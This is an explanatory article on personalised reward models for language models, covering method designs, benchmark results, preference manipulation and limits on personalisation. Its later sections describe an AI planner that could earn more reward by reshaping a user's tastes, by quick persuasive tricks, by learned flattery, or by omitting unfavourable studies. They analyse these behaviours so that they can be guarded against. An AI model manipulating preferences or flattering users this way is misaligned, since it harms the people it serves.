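Only the person eating the ice cream can say whether they prefer lemon or chocolate. A reward model trained on many people's pooled choices predicts what people in general would pick, so it can't determine which flavour a particular person prefers. A personal reward model also takes into account who is asking.

### Few choices from each person

An ordinary reward model computes $r(x,y)$, a score for reply $y$ to request $x$. A personal one computes $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses these scores to predict that user's choices, so the same reply can score differently for someone who loves vinegar and someone who hates it. But a personal model may have only fifteen comparisons from a user to learn from, while a shared model can have a million from many users.

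Fifteen comparisons reveal little about a person's taste. Suppose an eater's answers match their real taste 75% of the time. By a standard result in information theory, each answer then provides at most 0.19 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question. Fifteen answers provide at most 2.8 bits, enough to tell apart about seven kinds of eater, no matter which questions the developer picks.

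A model can also fit a person's past choices without learning their taste. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method, LoRe, which matched 99.5% of the choices it trained on but only 61% of new ones. Personal reward models therefore learn mostly from other users' data, and differ mainly in how they adapt to the individual.

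### Vectors and weights

One design gives each user a vector, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. In a method called VPL, an encoder computes the vector from the user's past choices, and developers train the encoder and the reward model together on all users' data. The trained encoder can then compute a vector for a new user from a few choices. Compressing choices into a vector can lose detail. For example, "likes vinegar on cabbage but not on rice" might become "likes vinegar".

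Another design, which LoRe uses, gives all users the same few reward functions and each user their own weights:

$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Suppose three shared functions score how sour, quick and rich a dinner is, and two users, Ana and Ben, weight them differently:

| | Sour | Quick | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar cabbage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Fried rice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
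| Ana's weights | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben's weights | −1 | 1 | 1 |

For Ana the cabbage scores 2.15 and the rice 1.0, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she picks the cabbage 76% of the time. For Ben the cabbage scores −0.2 and the rice 1.0, so it predicts that he picks the cabbage 23% of the time. If a developer pooled their choices, the two dinners would look almost equally good, although neither user thinks so. The developer has to learn only three numbers per person. In practice the functions have no labels, because training finds them along with the weights.

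LoRe allows only positive weights, so it needs a separate function for "not sour" to represent Ben's negative weight. Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with a version that allows negative weights, using simulated users with known tastes. With a single shared function, LoRe predicted 51% of choices and the other version predicted 89%. With two functions, LoRe did as well as the other version.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

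A new user has no weights yet. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning to train starting weights so that a small adjustment can fit them well to a new user. For each user in training, the method adjusts the weights by one step using a tenth of that user's choices, then tests them on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions to improve the test results. Users whose choices are hard to predict count for more.

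Suppose the starting weights are the average of Ana's and Ben's, (0.5, 0.75, 0.75), and a new user picks the cabbage over the rice. One training step of size 1 moves the weights to about (0.85, 0.80, 0.45). The predicted chance that this user would pick the cabbage again rises from 49% to 60%.

### Past choices as text

A language model can also read the user's history. The simplest version puts the user's earlier choices in the prompt, marks which reply they chose each time, and has the reward model score a new reply. This method needs no training for each user.

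Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models that are given a user's history use its "chosen" and "rejected" marks. They swapped the two marks throughout the history, so that it described a user with the opposite taste. After the swap, 85.95% of the predictions that had been right stayed the same. The models did use the history somehow, because including it raised training accuracy on one dataset from about 50% to over 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

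These reward models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow the marks better. Even a perfect model wouldn't change every prediction, since some replies are better for nearly everyone. But on one of the datasets, a shared reward model did no better than chance, so almost everything there depended on the user's taste.

A person's taste can first be described in a written profile. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads a user's past choices, describes the user, writes a weighted rubric for the current request and scores the replies with it. The user could read and correct such a profile, which isn't possible when the taste is stored as a vector.

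### A little training for each user

Wang and colleagues' own method changes the reward model slightly for each user. It takes a matrix $W$ inside the model and, for every past choice, makes the update

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^{\top}$$

$k^+$ and $k^-$ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected replies, $v$ is a direction linked to higher reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. After the update, replies that resemble the chosen ones score higher. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses the update exactly, and in the swap test 77.81% of the correct predictions changed. The method was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the history in the prompt.

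The gains in accuracy were large. On one dataset, the method predicted 75.4% of choices, against 69.6% for meta-learning, 53.3% for putting past choices in the prompt and 49.9% for a shared reward model. But all the users were simulated. Some chose answers for a particular quality and others followed mixtures of existing reward models, so their tastes were stable and, by design, sharply different.

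### Tests with real users

PRISM records the choices of about 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to language models about topics involving values. Reddit TLDR records which of two summaries of a Reddit post an annotator preferred. Cai and colleagues used data from 1,287 people in PRISM and 40 annotators in Reddit TLDR, with up to 100 training choices for each annotator. The table compares their results with those from other studies. Researchers had narrowed the datasets marked "Filtered" to choices where personalisation should matter.

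| Test | Whose choices | Shared reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' first dataset | Simulated users | 49.9% | 75.4% (brief training) |
| PRISM | Real people | 64.4% | 64.9% (meta-learning) |
| Reddit TLDR | Real annotators | 67.8% | 68.8% (meta-learning) |
| PRISM, filtered | Real people | 63.3% | 65.3% (written profile) |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | Real people | 67.2% | 72.7% (written profile) |

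With real people, the gain shrinks to a point or two on most tests. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, user vectors did no better than the shared reward on either dataset, and LoRe did worse on PRISM. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's few choices by having the model guess labels for replies nobody has rated. It reports the best average accuracy among eight methods on four benchmarks, including Reddit TLDR.

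The written profiles did best, but their judge model also writes an analysis before it chooses, and this step alone helped a reward model for stories agree with screenwriters. A smaller test by Zhang and colleagues isolates the effect of information about the user. OpenAI's o3 correctly predicted 62.4% of a sample of PRISM choices with no information about the person, 64.0% after inferring a profile, and 66.2% when it was also given the person's own requirements and the importance they gave to qualities such as fluency. Telling the judge what a person wants seems to help a little.

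Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal remainder, then deleted the remainder. On Community Alignment, another set of real choices, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The deletion made no difference even for people with 250 or more comparisons. For new users, adjusting to five of their choices made predictions 1.2 points worse.

To check that their method could detect personal taste, they added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. Personal rewards then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a shared reward. The method would presumably have detected strong, consistent differences in the original data if there were any, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that vary with the situation.

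They also found that a formatting error had inflated LoRe's earlier results. The published code stored chosen replies as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. Fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

Average accuracy can hide people whose choices the model predicts badly. Cai and colleagues' method gives extra weight to difficult users, but it still predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users. Chance could explain much of this. If the model were right 65% of the time for everybody, and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%.

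### Why a model that knows nothing of the user beats chance

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on questions from 2,830 users. Each question came with a rubric of about five things the user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to follow the rubric and another to avoid it, and a reward model had to pick the one that followed it. Without information about the user, the best reward model scored between 72% and 76%, depending on the topic.

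Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes overlap with what most people want. For example, one user's rubric asked for advice on communicating with a supervisor, and a general reward model already favours an answer that suggests talking to the boss. The answers that matched a user's wishes were also of slightly higher general quality. Annotators rated them about 4.9 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 4.4 for the others.

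Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% when given the user's rubric. The score is less impressive because the same model had written the answers from those rubrics, but it still shows that the hard part is working out what the user wants. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt made most reward models worse. When the history was first turned into a guessed rubric, the models recovered the loss and often improved further.

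The annotators compared answers with a rubric, and the people who had asked the questions never chose between the answers. Outsiders are poor judges of somebody else's taste. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators agreed only moderately about personalised answers, and reward models trained on their ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3 with those ratings.

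### Talking it through

If choices reveal so little, a developer can ask for reasons. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had 30 people build a verbal reward, meaning a language model that judges behaviour after reading a conversation with the user. In the main study, 21 of them judged whether a character gathering apples among its neighbours behaved respectfully:

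1. The person looked at a few varied examples and explained what was respectful or disrespectful about each.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was using, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered.
3. The person explained their verdict on the example that the model was least sure about.
4. The model used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

The person then labelled 50 cases. The verbal reward matched these labels 68% of the time, after adjusting for uneven numbers of respectful and disrespectful cases. A version without the reflective questions scored 59%. The other nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, where the verbal reward scored 65% with the reflective questions and 53% without them.

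Whether the verbal reward beat ordinary training depended on how much people differed. For respect, a small network trained on 30 labels from one person reached 59%, and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. For the car, where people agreed more, the same kinds of network reached 79% and 77%, well above the verbal reward. The conversations took about 16 to 18 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a user.

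Several participants changed their idea of respect because of the model's suggestions. They labelled the test cases after the conversation, so part of the gain may have arisen because the conversation shaped the taste it was meant to record.

*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, turns everyday remarks into reward code for a robot arm. One language model works out what a remark refers to and plans the stages of the task, and another writes the code. For example, after the remark "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the code subtracted points whenever the speed passed a limit. The robot trains on the new reward, the person watches a video of the result, and their next remark starts another round.

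Hired annotators made 116 such requests, almost all for simulated robots, and were more satisfied after 86% of them. The robots succeeded at the coded task 87% of the time on average, but that didn't always mean doing what the person wanted. One annotator asked for a ball to be pushed along the table to a spot beside a bin. The most successful robots picked the ball up and put it there, but the annotator preferred one that pushed it feebly and never got it to the spot. The method suits requests about speed and position, which a program can measure. A request like "Make the recipe more inviting" would be much harder to turn into code.

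### Moods and unspoken tastes

The same person may want a short answer while driving and a chatty one at home. A developer can add the situation $c$ to the reward, giving $r(x,y,u,c)$, but this leaves less data for each situation. Fifteen choices spread over three moods are only five per mood. Asking "quick or interesting tonight?" may be better than inferring the mood. Zhang and colleagues' rubrics change with the request. With o3 as the judge, they predicted 63.9% of the filtered PRISM choices, compared with 58.5% for a method that gives each user one fixed profile, but the methods also differ in other ways.

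Some people can't say what they like. One participant in the car study decided the hard cases by "vibes", and someone eating soup may know only that it tastes wrong. With enough examples, people's choices can capture such a taste when a conversation can't. A profile also contains less information about people who say little. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), replies written with the user's profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users but only 39.5% for silent ones. Length may have contributed, because most assistants wrote shorter replies when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most did worst.

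### Tastes that the system changes

Developers who build a personal reward model treat the user's taste as something to discover, but a planner that cooks for someone every night can also change what they like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a reward function that changes over time, partly in response to the AI's actions. The developer then has to decide which version of the person should judge the result.

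Suppose an eater gives freshly cooked dinners 6 points a night and dinners covered in bottled sauce 2. After five nights of sauce they get used to it, and from then on they give it 8. If the reward for each night is the eater's rating at the time, $H$ nights of fresh cooking total $6H$ points and $H$ nights of sauce total $8H-30$. Training that maximizes the total over more than 15 nights therefore favors the sauce.

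Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should judge. Four of them would treat the sauce as follows:

| Who judges the dinners | What happens | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The eater each night | The planner changes the taste if it looks far enough ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The eater at the end | Five nights are enough to make the change worthwhile | Ignores what the person wanted before |
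| The eater at the start | The planner never serves the sauce | Holds people to a taste they might have outgrown |
| Every version of the eater, each with a veto | The original eater rules out the sauce if their own cooking is better than 2 | Often permits the planner to do nothing at all |

All eight either leave room for unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful. Judging by the person's original wishes doesn't even guarantee that the person stays the same. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an assistant helps a man become a poet, as he wanted, and he then hates being one.

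The calculation doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Every number would be the same if the sauce were replaced with bitter greens that the eater dislikes for five nights and then comes to love, though most people would call the greens an education and the sauce a trick. Asking for the person's consent in advance separates many such cases, because someone can agree to learn to like bitter greens, but few would agree to be made easier to please.

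This also complicates the remedy for slow harms, which is to look further ahead. A longer horizon lets training count the effects of months of salty food, but it also gives the planner time to earn more reward by changing the eater's tastes. Looking only one dinner ahead removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but not for quick tricks such as an exciting description of a dull dish. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

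The examples are invented, so they show what a reward can favour, not how often this happens in real systems. A developer could look for such drift by comparing the tastes of people who use the planner with those of similar people who don't. Retraining the personal reward model every month wouldn't reveal the problem, because the eater would sincerely ask for more sauce.

### Where personalisation should stop

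The case for individual rewards is strongest in matters of taste, where no preference is wrong. If a meal planner gives Ana the dinners Ben likes, she is worse off and nobody benefits. A shared reward also tends to reflect the majority's tastes, so it serves people with unusual tastes worst. Individual rewards can also discourage flattery, since some users want blunt criticism that the average rater would mark down.

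One argument for shared standards is that a reward fitted to one person's taste could weaken other qualities, such as safety. Zhang and colleagues quote a PRISM participant who rated the importance of helpfulness at 100, factuality at 98 and safety at 29. The low safety rating might mean that this person is tired of needless warnings. But if the reward is a sum weighted by these ratings, a recipe's charm could make up for instructions that leave the chicken undercooked. The host may also serve the dish to guests, and whether it is safe for someone with a peanut allergy doesn't depend on the host's taste.

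A gate handles most of this by applying the same checks for everyone and counting the personal reward only for replies that pass. The user can decide how much detail the planner gives and how simply it explains the facts, but not whether salt raises blood pressure. The checks must also cover omissions, because a planner that learns that a user enjoys good news about red wine could mention only the favourable studies without saying anything false.

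Flattery is harder to handle, because some people sincerely like it and a personal reward model can learn which compliments work on them. Pleasing users can also harm them in ways they don't notice. But the planner can be both warm and accurate, as in "Lovely idea, but the rice needs ten more minutes." Telling the user that the dish is "perfect as it is" would be false. The personal reward should control how warm the planner is, and the shared check should control what it tells the user about the rice.

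One objection to shared standards is that someone has to write them, and they may simply be the developer's preferences. This matters little for questions like whether undercooked chicken is safe, but it is more serious for values. When Blair and colleagues asked 21 participants to judge respectful behaviour, only one pair used the same set of criteria, so a single standard of respect would have overruled nearly all of them on some point.

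A developer might therefore publish a short list of checks that apply to every user, covering false claims, danger and harm to other people, and leave contested values to the user where only the user is affected. For the rest of the reward, the tests with real people suggest starting from the shared score and adding a personal part only if it improves predictions of that user's new choices. Users should also be able to read what the system has concluded about them and delete entries, such as a meal planner's note that someone "likes sauce".
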